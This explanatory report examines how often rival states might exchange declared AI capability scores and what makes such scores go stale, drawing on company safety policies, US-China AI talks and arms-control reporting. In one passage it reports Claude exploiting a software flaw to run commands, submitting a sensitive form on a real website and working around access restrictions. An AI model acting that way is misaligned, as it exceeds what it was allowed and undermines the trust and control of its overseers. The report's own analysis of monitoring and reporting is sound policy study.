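# How often states should report AI capability scores to each other, and when a declared score expires

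## What a declared capability score is and why it goes out of date

A capability score is the result of a test that measures how well an artificial intelligence (AI) model performs a type of task, such as writing software, answering questions in virology or breaking into computer networks. Companies and government institutes run these tests largely to judge what a model could do if someone misused it or if it ran without supervision. A *declared score* is a result that one government formally reports to another, possibly a rival, so that neither has to guess at the other's abilities. No known agreement between states provides for such reports, so evidence about how they would work comes mainly from the safety policies of AI companies, domestic law and arms control.

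*Staleness* is the gap between a declared score and what the state's models can do by the time someone relies on the score. Suppose a government declares in January that its best model completed 40 of 100 tasks in a test of network intrusion. In September, a rival state finds intruders in the control systems of a power company and has to decide within hours whether the government's AI could have done this unaided. Judging by the January score, it probably could not. But engineers have had eight months to improve the AI, and if it can now complete 80 of the tasks, the rival may blame the wrong party or prepare for the wrong attack.

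A declared score goes stale when the capability it measures changes, so a year-old score is still good if nothing has changed, while a week-old score is stale if a much stronger model came into service yesterday. A score that was wrong when declared, because the government tested carelessly or lied, is a separate problem that no reporting schedule would fix.

### What the number describes

A capability score applies to a specific combination of model, test, scaffold, compute budget and date, though people often quote it as if it applied to the model alone.

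A *scaffold* is software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to work through many steps. A language model on its own only produces text, but a scaffold lets it run a command on a computer, read the output, store a note and choose the next command, hundreds of times over. The same model may fail nearly every intrusion task without a scaffold and complete many with one.

A score also depends on the budget for *test-time compute*, the computation a model spends while answering. Testers can raise this budget without changing the model by letting it reason for longer or try again. If a model has a 10 percent chance of completing any given task on one attempt, its attempts are independent, and testers can recognize a success, then its chance of completing the task at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.1)^*k*. On a 100-task test, this model would score about 10 with one attempt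 per task and about 65 with ten. Real gains are usually smaller because tasks differ in difficulty. A model that always completes ten of the tasks and never completes the other ninety will score 10 however often it tries. The single-attempt score alone therefore cannot distinguish these two models.

Testers also vary in *elicitation*, the effort they put into getting a model's best performance, for instance by writing better instructions or building a scaffold suited to the task. A low score can therefore result from a weak model or a half-hearted test. Even a new score of "40 of 100" would be hard for a rival to use if it were declared without details of the scaffold, budget and elicitation.

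### Four causes of staleness

One reason a declared score goes out of date is that people learn to use the same model better. Someone writes a better scaffold, finds better instructions or pays for more test-time compute, without changing the model's weights (the numerical values that training produces). This work costs much less than the original training, leaves little for outsiders to observe, and can be done by customers and the developer alike.

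The developer may also train the model further, on examples of a particular task (fine-tuning) or by rewarding successful attempts. This changes the model's weights, but the developer may keep the same name. The term *post-training enhancement* covers any technique that raises a model's performance after its main training, including fine-tuning, tools, scaffolds and choosing among many answers. A *fixed model* has finished its main training, and any later improvement comes only from cheap further work or better use. Its score can therefore still rise, sometimes by enough to matter. It is less clear how much extra training turns a fixed model into a new one. Some company policies require new tests once a model's *effective compute*, which is training computation adjusted for better methods, has grown by a set amount.

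A score also goes out of date when a stronger model replaces the one that was tested. A score declared in January may still be accurate for that model but understate the state's current capability. The rival state can see public releases, but models that developers use internally are harder to see. The declaring government may not know about them either, since private companies build most of these systems.

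A test can stop measuring ability well even when the models do nothing unusual. It saturates when models complete nearly all of its tasks. A rise from 97 to 99 may then understate a large gain in ability, because the test has no harder tasks that would measure it. Its designers may respond by removing faulty tasks and adding difficult ones. After the revision, a score of 60 can reflect a stronger model than a 70 did before.

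Repeating the January test in September would expose only some of these changes.

| Cause | What has changed | Result of repeating January's test |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of the same model | Scaffold, instructions or test-time compute | About 40 again, unless testers adopt the new methods as well |
| Further training | The model's weights | A higher score if testers have the current version; about 40 if they kept the January copy |
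| Replacement | Which model is the state's strongest | About 40 again, until testers switch to the new model |
| Saturation or revision of the test | The scale of measurement | A score stuck near the maximum, or one that January's figure no longer matches |

Since developers mostly improve their models, an old score will usually understate what a state can do. A rival state can guess that the score is too low without knowing by how much.

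### Scores as a confidence-building measure

A *confidence-building measure* is a step between rival states, such as exchanging data, meant to reduce misjudgment without limiting forces or technology. Declaring AI capability scores would be one. The practice spread during the Cold War. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) gives examples such as hotlines for nuclear crises, reports on weapon transfers, invitations to watch military exercises, and the exchanges of data on troop movements under the Treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe. States often join such measures voluntarily. They are easier to negotiate than a treaty and can start small, but governments can discard them more easily.

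The proceedings record a workshop that OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California hosted for people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. The participants looked for measures suited to foundation models, which are large general-purpose models. Their list includes crisis hotlines, incident sharing, published descriptions of models, watermarks for AI-made content, joint exercises, and "dataset and evaluation sharing". An evaluation is a test of a model, so the last item comes closest to a declared score, but it is broader because two parties can share a test without sharing their own models' results.

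Shoker and colleagues see an advantage in measures that governments can revise as they go, because nobody knows for certain what a newly trained model can do and testers often discover abilities later. That argument applies well to capability scores. Their account of why governments might cooperate applies less well. They concede that states resist agreements that expose too much about national capabilities, but argue that safety research is separate enough from performance research for rivals to work together on safety alone. A capability score falls partly in both categories, because it reveals a model's performance even if it doesn't reveal how engineers built the model.

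The workshop considered system cards, documents in which a developer sets out a model's intended uses, its limits and the results of adversarial testing. Outsiders have trouble verifying them, and Shoker and colleagues warn that adversaries may have reasons to exaggerate or under-report what their models can do. A government that receives a declared score would face the same doubt, which becomes harder to resolve as the score ages. If the rival's model later does far better than its declared figure, the rival may have deliberately under-reported when it declared the score, or it may have improved the model since.

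### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have begun to discuss AI, but not capability scores. On September 20, 2026, after meeting Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent wanted the relationship to move from opacity toward transparency, according to *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026). Four days later, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI as part of the latest round of trade consultations, according to *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (Qin Yanling, 2026).

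At a summit in Washington, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping turned these contacts into an agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes the statements that each government issued. Both provide for a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. The White House text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. It gives the date of the next exchange as "by November 2026", while the Chinese text has "in November 2026". Neither passage mentions test results. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) still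 found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

Bessent came closer to discussing testing in a speech in New York on November 10. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), quotes an expectation that the two sides would "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". These practices are methods, such as which tests to run, which scaffolds to use and how to keep the test environment secure. Two governments could share all of them without disclosing any results. But they would probably have to share methods before exchanging scores, because a rival can interpret a score only if it knows how the other side's testers produced it.

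I found no report that the November round of the dialogue took place or produced anything, although Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which mentions no exchange of test results. Trump told NBC that both leaders favored "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed a definition, according to the news aggregator BigGo Finance in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On November 24, Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), on the Chinese news site Caixin (财新网), still described the next session only as scheduled for that month.

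Even a fully working incident channel would not give states declared scores, which would describe what a model can do before anything has happened. Abiri points out that incident notification happens only after something has gone wrong, and proposes that the two countries turn next to what developers must do before they release a powerful system. A lack of reports means, at most, that no one has had an accident worth reporting, and a state's models could double their score on an intrusion test between January and September without causing one.

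Incident alerts could carry some of the same information as declared scores if the two governments defined "incident" broadly. Shoker and colleagues left open what should count as an incident, and suggested that new and dangerous capabilities might form a category apart from large-scale misuse. Under such a definition, discovering that a model can design a biological agent would call for an alert. Chinese commentary points to a narrower use. The state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天) gave examples of incidents in which models escape or slip out of control. Citing a person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side, it expected the November talks to cover a common grading of AI risks, rules for reporting incidents, and wider participation by other countries. The common grading matters more for scores, because two states that cannot agree on what a serious risk is will have trouble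 agreeing on which capabilities to measure.

A channel also works only if someone answers. In February 2023, during the crisis over a Chinese balloon that crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused a hotline call from the US defense secretary, an episode that Shoker and colleagues discuss. If states declared their scores in calm periods, each would at least have a figure for the other when a call went unanswered, though the figure would be less useful the more out of date it was.

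### Four answers

People who have considered how to keep test results current fall into roughly four camps. Some want states to report every set number of months, regardless of what has happened; the interval between declarations is called the *reporting cycle*. Others want reports tied to an *update trigger*, an event or measured change that obliges a state to report before the next regular date, such as the completion of a new model or a set rise in effective compute.

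Under a different proposal, the government would declare a ceiling instead of the measured score, along with a date on which the declaration expires. The ceiling would be the score plus a *margin*, an allowance for gains expected before the next test. In the example above, the January declaration might read "no more than 60 of 100 until July", and in September the rival would know that it no longer had a valid figure. The remaining camp doubts that more frequent scores would solve the problem. Its members prefer either a *re-evaluation rule*, which sets when and by what methods testers must re-examine a declared model, or an exchange of information that changes more slowly than scores do.

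Most advocates of these positions were arguing about how often a company should re-test its own models and what it owes the public or its own government. A government can demand a domestic company's records and punish the company for reporting late, but it has no such power over a rival state. An argument that holds for company reporting may therefore fail for reporting between states.

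## The case for reporting on a fixed calendar

Under a fixed calendar, each government would declare its scores on agreed dates, such as the first day of January, April, July and October, whether or not anything had changed. The main advantage is that if a report due on July 1 did not arrive, a rival government would know straight away that something had gone wrong and could ask about it. If governments promise to report only important changes, a rival that receives nothing between January and September cannot tell whether the models have stayed the same, officials thought the changes too small to mention, or someone is hiding a large one.

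An invented example shows how much a missed date might reveal. Suppose the rival sees a 30 percent chance that the other state's models have improved greatly since April. Suppose also that 5 percent of all reports miss their date for ordinary reasons, such as a slow ministry, and that a government with a large gain to hide would withhold 40 percent of the reports it could have sent on time. The probability of a missed date is then 5 percent without a large gain and 1 − 0.95 × 0.6, or 43 percent, with one. By Bayes' rule, the rival should raise its estimate from 30 percent to (0.3 × 0.43) / (0.3 × 0.43 + 0.7 × 0.05), or about 79 percent. If half of all reports missed their date for ordinary reasons, however, a missed date would raise the estimate only to about 38 percent.

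With a fixed calendar, states also don't have to decide whether a change is big enough to report. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has found such decisions hard. Its safety policy calls for stronger precautions once AI research by AI crosses the threshold of doubling the pace of progress. The company revised the definition of this threshold in April 2026 and again in July, when it conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In August it put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the nonprofit evaluator METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from a private version of the company's analysis. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, although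 most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not.

These two parties were cooperating and had much of the same data. Rival states would have less data and less goodwill, and the government that had to decide would often prefer to say "not yet". In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund describe that temptation under the company's earlier policy. Crossing a threshold brought costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare that it had crossed one. When a report is due regardless, a government gains less by arguing that nothing important has happened.

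Fixed reporting dates can also cover models that are never released to the public. A rule triggered by product launches misses a model that a company uses only for its own research, even if that model is the strongest in the country. A calendar rule can require the best score on a given day, wherever the model is running. If both sides report for the same day, neither has to go first and the two scores describe the same moment. METR tried a common period in a pilot that examined AI agents at work inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gives a single assessment window, from February 16 to March 16.

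### Anthropic's Risk Reports

The most developed calendar of this kind is Anthropic's. On February 24, 2026, the company released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, and committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes what the company's models can do, what harm they might cause, which safeguards are in place, and why the company thinks continuing is justified. The reports use test results as part of the evidence, but their readers are employees and the public, and no rival state sends a report in return.

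Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on July 8. It combines regular reports with two duties that can arise between them.

| Occasion | What Anthropic must analyze | When |
|---|---|---|
| Regular Risk Report | Every publicly deployed model, plus internal models whose risks significantly exceed those of models in an earlier Risk Report | Every three to six months |
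| Public release of a model significantly more capable than any whose risks the company has publicly analyzed | That model | On release |
| Finding that an internal model's risks significantly exceed those of any publicly analyzed model | That model | Within 30 days of the finding |

For internal models, the relevant risks are automated research and misalignment in high-stakes settings (a model pursuing aims that its developers did not intend). Anthropic must include any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, but otherwise decides which internal models are risky enough to count. The calendar therefore removes the need for judgment only for public models, although outsiders would most like it removed for internal ones. The 30-day limit starts when the company makes its finding, not when it starts using the model, so a slow assessment postpones the deadline.

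Each report describes the situation as of a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic introduced this gap in July because it wanted the reports to be more thorough than the system cards that accompany new models, and to remain applicable for several months. Writers no longer have to include last-minute developments. However, every report is somewhat out of date when it appears, and by the end of a six-month cycle the latest one can describe a situation from seven months earlier.

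Reporting on a fixed date can reveal models that a company does not plan to release. Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on August 14, 2026, disclosed an internal model called Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains and does not intend to release. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Claude Mythos 5. On a broad index of capability, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates with about a month of progress.

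A rule based on the broad index might well have failed to cover Model 2. Anthropic's own rules for the time between reports might also have failed to cover it, since they compare an internal model with everything the company has publicly analyzed, including the latest system cards. The regular report instead compares it with the older models in an earlier Risk Report. A model slightly ahead of the last system card can therefore go unreported under the interim rules but still be covered by the regular report, and Model 2, "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", looks like such a case.

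The same report carried bad news that had little to do with any new model. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a lapse in its safeguards against biological weapons, which lasted from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An obligation to report new capabilities would not have covered a faulty filter. But the public heard of the problem about four months after it ended, which shows how slowly a half-yearly calendar can work.

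#### Why the company chose dates, and what analysts made of them

Anthropic's announcement of Version 3.0 (2026) cited the transparency and accountability of its decisions as reasons for the new measures. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, also argued that because a Risk Report cannot block a release, its writers have less reason to soften their findings. The argument has some force between states too. A government may be more candid about a score if no sanction or limit depends on it, which is how a confidence-building measure is supposed to work.

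Williams and Freund welcomed the coverage of internal models, because a model can be dangerous before its release. They also welcomed the requirement that Anthropic explain its decisions to proceed, which they knew of no other leading company doing in a structured way. They compared the reports' contents with those of the quarterly catastrophic-risk reports that California's SB 53 requires. One of their concerns was that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. The current policy requires outside review when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits information that matters to the assessment. Anthropic also briefs its Long-Term Benefit Trust regularly on the reports, and must arrange a public or private review if the Trust asks for one.

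In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Mowshowitz objected that three to six months is a long time when new models appear every two months, and asked how anyone could assess capabilities on a schedule unconnected with releases. The duties between reports addressed much of that complaint. After reading the August report, Mowshowitz called the earlier skepticism mistaken, because the company had revealed a good deal that it could have withheld. Mowshowitz still remarked that the report's coverage date was a month old, a delay that would have seemed fine a year earlier.

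Anthropic's original policy set a shorter interval of three months between comprehensive tests, and in 2024 the company finished one round three days late. Anthropic's log of changes to the policy (2026) attributes the delay to work on elicitation, which produced better tests. Some of that year's tests still lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and keeping the best. The company then extended the interval to six months because it found that testing every three months led teams to put frequency ahead of thoroughness. A government that shortened its reporting cycle could have the same problem and report recent scores that understate what its models can do.

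#### The gaps between reports

Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February, was soon out of date. It covered models up to Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) published its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* on May 8, about ten weeks after the report. By then Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and METR noted that neither the report nor the review applied to it. Under the interim rules, Anthropic issued a separate risk report on Mythos Preview, and judged the overall risk to be very low but higher than for earlier models.

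METR's review of the August report took even longer, coming out on November 5, sixteen weeks after the coverage date. States that wanted someone to check each other's scores would face similar delays, and with quarterly reports the checkers would always be one report behind.

By October, Anthropic had decided that system cards and Risk Reports were not enough, and it was trying to publish separate reports on model behavior more often. As part of that effort, it released *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) without waiting for the next Risk Report. The report describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, sent a sensitive form through a real website, or worked around access restrictions. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies, and Anthropic briefed the White House.

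### Other calendars in AI

The *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science that Yoshua Bengio chairs with the backing of some thirty countries, began as a yearly publication. Its first full edition appeared in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. In October and November 2025 the team added two shorter Key Updates because, it said, the field moves too quickly for one report a year. The October update covered capabilities and attributed much of the recent progress to new training techniques and more computation at the time of use, changes that make an existing model's score out of date. The November update covered safeguards. Dividing the subject kept each update short, and two governments could do something similar by declaring intrusion scores every quarter and slower-moving subjects once a year.

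The Group of Seven's calendar is slower. Its Hiroshima AI Process produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and in February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) opened a reporting framework in which companies answer a common questionnaire about how they follow the code. The OECD asks participants to update their answers each year. The framework is meant to make companies' practices visible and comparable. A year is a reasonable interval for that but too long for capability scores, because a company's models change more often than its procedures for managing risk.

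Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, measures capabilities through a platform it launched in November 2025. The platform tests leading Chinese and foreign models for risks in areas such as cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control, with results every quarter. The tests have to be repeated because their purpose is to track how the risks change. Concordia needs no government's permission to test publicly available models, so the quarterly tests would continue even if official relations broke down. It cannot test models that developers have not released. Quarterly results from outside testers could still set a minimum for a declared score. If Concordia's testers get 55 out of 100 from a public Chinese model, a declared score of 40 on the same test would need an explanation.

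### Two yearly exchanges between states

Rival governments have exchanged military data on fixed dates for decades. The states of Europe, North America and Central Asia first adopted the Vienna Document in 1990 and last revised it in 2011. Under it, each participant reports yearly on the organization, personnel and major weapons of its forces. The data are due by December 15 and describe those forces as of the following January 1. Each government is therefore making a short forecast, and it can hardly blame an error on changes that happened after it sent the data. Participants may also visit the units that others declare.

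The exchange mostly worked while relations were tolerable. After its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia stopped supplying its data. This was clearly deliberate, since the due date had passed and Russia had a long record of reporting. But the other participants learned little from it that the war had not already made obvious, and they lost the figures when they most needed them. Russia's last declaration remained usable for some purposes because an army cannot double its tanks in a few months, but an AI score of the same age would be much less useful.

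States have reported less reliably under the Biological Weapons Convention. The treaty has no inspectorate, and in 1986 its members agreed to exchange yearly returns on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. In 1991 they added biodefense programs, vaccine plants and past weapons programs. Each return is due by April 15 and covers the previous calendar year. In most years, fewer than half of the members sent a return, and many of those that did were late. Participation has since risen above half.

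States face no penalty for failing to send a return, and many of those that send none have few laboratories and few officials to fill in forms. A rival therefore cannot infer much from a missing return, as in the invented case above where ordinary lateness affected half of all reports. A punctual return does not prove honesty either, since the Soviet Union took part in the late 1980s while it ran a very large secret weapons program.

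An exchange of AI scores between two governments would have some advantages over this system, because each would notice a missing report on the first day and neither could plead a lack of staff. But the Vienna and biological weapons reporting dates work, to the extent that they do, for things that change slowly. A yearly AI score would arrive on time but be of little use for most of the year. The New START nuclear treaty, by contrast, combined regular dates with triggers, as does the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

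### Paperwork without news

In a submission in the German lobby register, industry objected that six-monthly reports produce redundant paperwork. If a model has not changed, company staff must spend time writing a report from which the authorities learn nothing new, and officials must spend time reading it.

In 1991, the members of the Biological Weapons Convention addressed part of this complaint with a form that takes minutes to complete, on which a state can declare that it has nothing new to report. Such a declaration is useful to a rival state because a government that signs one in July has said that January's score still stands, and will have to answer for it if that proves false. It also tells a foreign government that the model is unchanged, which the company already knows but the foreign government does not.

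A "nothing new" form takes little work only if officials can fill it in without fresh tests. An unchanged model can do better with an improved scaffold, and to find out, the government would have to rerun the January test with the new scaffold, which takes more work than the paperwork. Anthropic had difficulty with testing in 2024 and responded by testing less often. Governments could reduce the work by repeating a small set of tests each quarter and the full set once or twice a year. Another way to save work appears in Anthropic's current policy, under which the company expects to analyze similar models together in a single report, as long as it can justify the grouping.

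How much a report repeats the previous one also depends on how fast AI is changing. Mowshowitz counted 104 pages in the first Risk Report and 186 in the second, and found almost all of the second meaningfully new. Because nearly six months had passed between them, the second report contained too much news, and much of it was already old.

### Advances timed to fall after a report

A state that knows the reporting date can plan around it. If scores are due on July 1, it can hold back a new model until July 2 and then use it for three months before reporting it. It could also train the model on schedule and postpone the test, so that it has no new score to declare on July 1. Anthropic's rules allow similar choices, because the company picks the publication date within a three-month window and the coverage date within the 30 days before publication. There is no evidence that it has used this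 freedom to hide an advance, and a company that publishes voluntarily has less reason to do so than a government facing a rival.

Delaying a model is expensive, however, because private companies build most of the models, compete with each other, and lose money when a finished model sits unused. A government would have to force them to wait or pay them for it. Postponing a test is easier, so the report should cover every model that exists on the coverage date, tested or not. A government would then have to declare any untested model, which would warn its rival that the existing score may be too low.

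Each report could also look back over the interval. Anthropic must discuss any decision made between Risk Reports to put a relevant internal model into use, and say whether the decision still seems reasonable. If states had to give the date each new model entered service, a rival could see whether large advances kept arriving in the first week of July. One July arrival would prove nothing, but four in a row would be hard to explain as coincidence. This remedy works slowly, however, and relies on truthful dates.

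Irregular dates would make it harder for a state to hide an advance between reports, because it could no longer be sure of three months without one. Each side might have the right to call for an extra report at short notice once or twice a year. But a sudden request during a crisis might itself look hostile, and testers would have less time to do careful work.

An advance can also fall between reporting dates by chance. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended share prospectus that it had met its threshold for automated research. This was three months after the August report and several days before the next could fall due under the policy's minimum interval. Zinner found no separate notice in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Neither of the policy's interim duties clearly applied, because both concern the risks of a particular model, and the company had based its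 finding on its overall rate of progress and on models it expected to build. The company owed investors the information before they bought shares, but a rival government would have had no such claim until the next reporting date.

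## The case for reporting when the model changes

A government could promise its rival a new score whenever an agreed update trigger occurs, rather than on fixed dates. The rival would then learn of a sudden gain within days or weeks.

Reporting when the model changes can be fast. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Its staff had tested the model over the previous few days and reached that conclusion the night before. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model counts as critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. Two governments that exchanged scores on the first day of each quarter would have waited another 55 days, until October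 1. A government would probably take longer than a company to approve such a notice, but it could take several weeks and still send it before then.

Reporting on change also spares testers from repeating a full set of tests on an unchanged model, which answers the complaint about redundant paperwork. A state gains nothing by holding back a model until the day after a scheduled report, because the duty to report starts with the change.

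The rule also changes what an old score means. On a fixed calendar, a January score describes the model's capability only in January. But if a government has promised to report any rise of ten tasks or more, its rival can infer in May that a model that scored 40 out of 100 in January is still below 50. The rival has to trust that the government would notice such a rise and report it.

### What can set off a report

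Both governments need to be able to recognize the event that triggers a report. Company policies, laws and treaties suggest five candidates.

| Trigger | Example of a rule between states | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Report when effective compute has grown fourfold since the last declared model | Misses gains from scaffolds and test-time compute |
| Material change to the model or its tools | Report after significant further training, or when the model gets new tools | Someone has to judge what is material |
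| Jump in score | Report when the score rises by ten tasks | Works only if someone runs the test, and scores vary by chance |
| Danger threshold | Report when testers cannot rule out that a model could break into well-defended systems unaided | Reveals nothing about gains that stay below the threshold |
| First internal use | Report when a developer's staff start working with a new model | Covers many unimportant models, and outsiders cannot see the event |

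Although scores are what the states exchange, a jump in score is an unreliable trigger for a report, because an unchanged model's score varies from test to test. Suppose a model has a 40 percent chance of completing each of 100 tasks. Its score will average 40, with a standard deviation of about 5, and the difference between two separate runs will have a standard deviation of about 7. If the rule required a report after a rise of five tasks, an unchanged model would trigger it in roughly a quarter of repeat tests. A rise of 15 would rarely happen by chance, but a threshold that high would leave real gains of ten or twelve tasks unreported. Testers can reduce this variation by running each task several times, at greater cost.

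Danger thresholds pick out the changes that matter most, and Astra shows that they can produce a fast report, but they are hard to apply when a model is close to the threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. Anticipating this problem, the company had promised when it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. It is usually easier to tell whether one model is better than another than whether it has crossed a threshold that nobody can measure exactly. Two governments could do the same by naming a reference model and reporting any model that is clearly stronger.

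A new model first adds to what a state can do when its developer begins using it internally. The leading companies' policies do not make first internal use a trigger by itself. Google requires its full assessment before a model's first external deployment. OpenAI's framework for complying with frontier AI laws covers models it has released and, in some cases, internal models that might circumvent human oversight. A treaty that relied on these policies would therefore miss some models during the months when only their developers had them.

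### The history of computation triggers

Companies first tied their tests mainly to training computation. Anthropic's original *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, called for tests after every fourfold jump in effective compute, even during training. Effective compute also counts better methods, so a developer that doubles both its computation and the efficiency of its methods has reached a fourfold jump. The policy also called for tests every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools.

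The company chose the factor of four to fit a safety buffer of six. Suppose a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. The warning tests should then trigger at 100, a sixth of that. A model that doesn't trigger them at 99 units can train until the next test, at 396. That test will give a warning while the model is still well short of 600, so the company can stop in time. If the company tested only after every eightfold increase, the next test would come at 792 units, when the model was already dangerous.

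The arithmetic depends on knowing where 600 lies, and Anthropic found that it did not know. After the first year, Anthropic reported that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish the sixfold buffer, because its techniques could not give confident predictions. It dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024. A state that relied on a similar buffer would have the same difficulty.

Other companies chose different factors. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published as a trial version in December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's October 2024 revision kept the factor of four but lengthened the fixed period to six months.

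How often such a rule leads to a test depends on the pace of progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains what doubling that pace would mean with the example of a year in which computation and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold, so effective compute grows ninefold. If growth is steady at that rate, a trigger set at a *k*-fold increase in effective compute goes off every 12 × ln *k* / ln 9 months.

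| Policy | Growth that called for a test | Fixed period | Months between computation triggers at ninefold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4 times | 3 months | 7.6 |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than 2 times | None | 3.8 |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 times | 3 months of fine-tuning progress | 9.8 |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4 times | 6 months of fine-tuning and similar work | 7.6 |

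If the pace doubled, so that effective compute grew 81-fold in a year, each interval in the last column would halve without anyone renegotiating the rule, which is an advantage over a calendar. But at ninefold growth, the fixed periods at Anthropic and Google DeepMind would have run out before the computation triggers went off, so the calendar would mostly have set the timing in policies that people remember for their computation rules. These intervals assume smooth growth, but in practice a single new model can use several times as much computation as the last and set off the trigger at once.

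Developers plan a training run's computation in advance, so a government could know the date of the next trigger before the model exists. A computation threshold also leaves less to argue about than a word like "material". But the threshold has to be relative, because a treaty with a fixed amount would soon produce reports about ordinary models. The European Union's AI Act uses a fixed amount, and presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). The experts who drafted the EU's safety code had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the strictest duties. In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass this mark within a few years.

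### What training computation misses

Suppose engineers build a better scaffold for a model that has finished training, and its score in the network intrusion test rises from 40 to 80. Its training computation hasn't changed. Its effective compute, as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defined it, hasn't changed either, because that measure was based on the performance of the pretrained model, before anyone adds tools or further training. If a state had to report only when computation changed, it could double its score without having to tell its rival.

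To cover this gap, Anthropic's policy also required new tests once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation work had accumulated. It counted this work in calendar months because, it explained, nobody yet had a metric for such improvements. So the company that did most to develop the computation trigger fell back on a set period for the gains that make a fixed model's score out of date.

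The gap has widened since the first policies. By April 2025, OpenAI was releasing better models more often than before, which it attributed to advances in reasoning that unlock new capabilities with less training than earlier methods needed. OpenAI's preview system card for GPT-5.6 shows performance as a curve across levels of reasoning effort rather than a single score. A customer or government can move along that curve by paying for more computation per answer, without activating any trigger based on training.

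A rule for test-time compute could require a report when the largest budget that a state's testers use has grown by some factor, or when the whole curve of scores against compute has shifted upward. The first option is easy to write but hard to enforce, because any user with enough money can exceed the testers' budget. The second requires new tests at several budgets, so it is in effect a score trigger.

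### What the companies' policies require now

All three companies have replaced their computation figures with rules that rely more on judgment. Anthropic made the change in February 2026, when it switched to Risk Reports with separate analyses between them.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) works in two stages. After further training, staff check whether the updated model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. They look at its size, its origin and its results on general benchmarks, and may add quick automated versions of the danger tests. If the change is large enough to undermine the earlier finding that the risks were acceptable, the company carries out a full assessment before releasing the new version. This saves work because staff run the full assessment only when the first check shows a need for it. However, the first check may miss a model that improves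 in one dangerous skill but not on general benchmarks, unless staff also run the quick danger tests.

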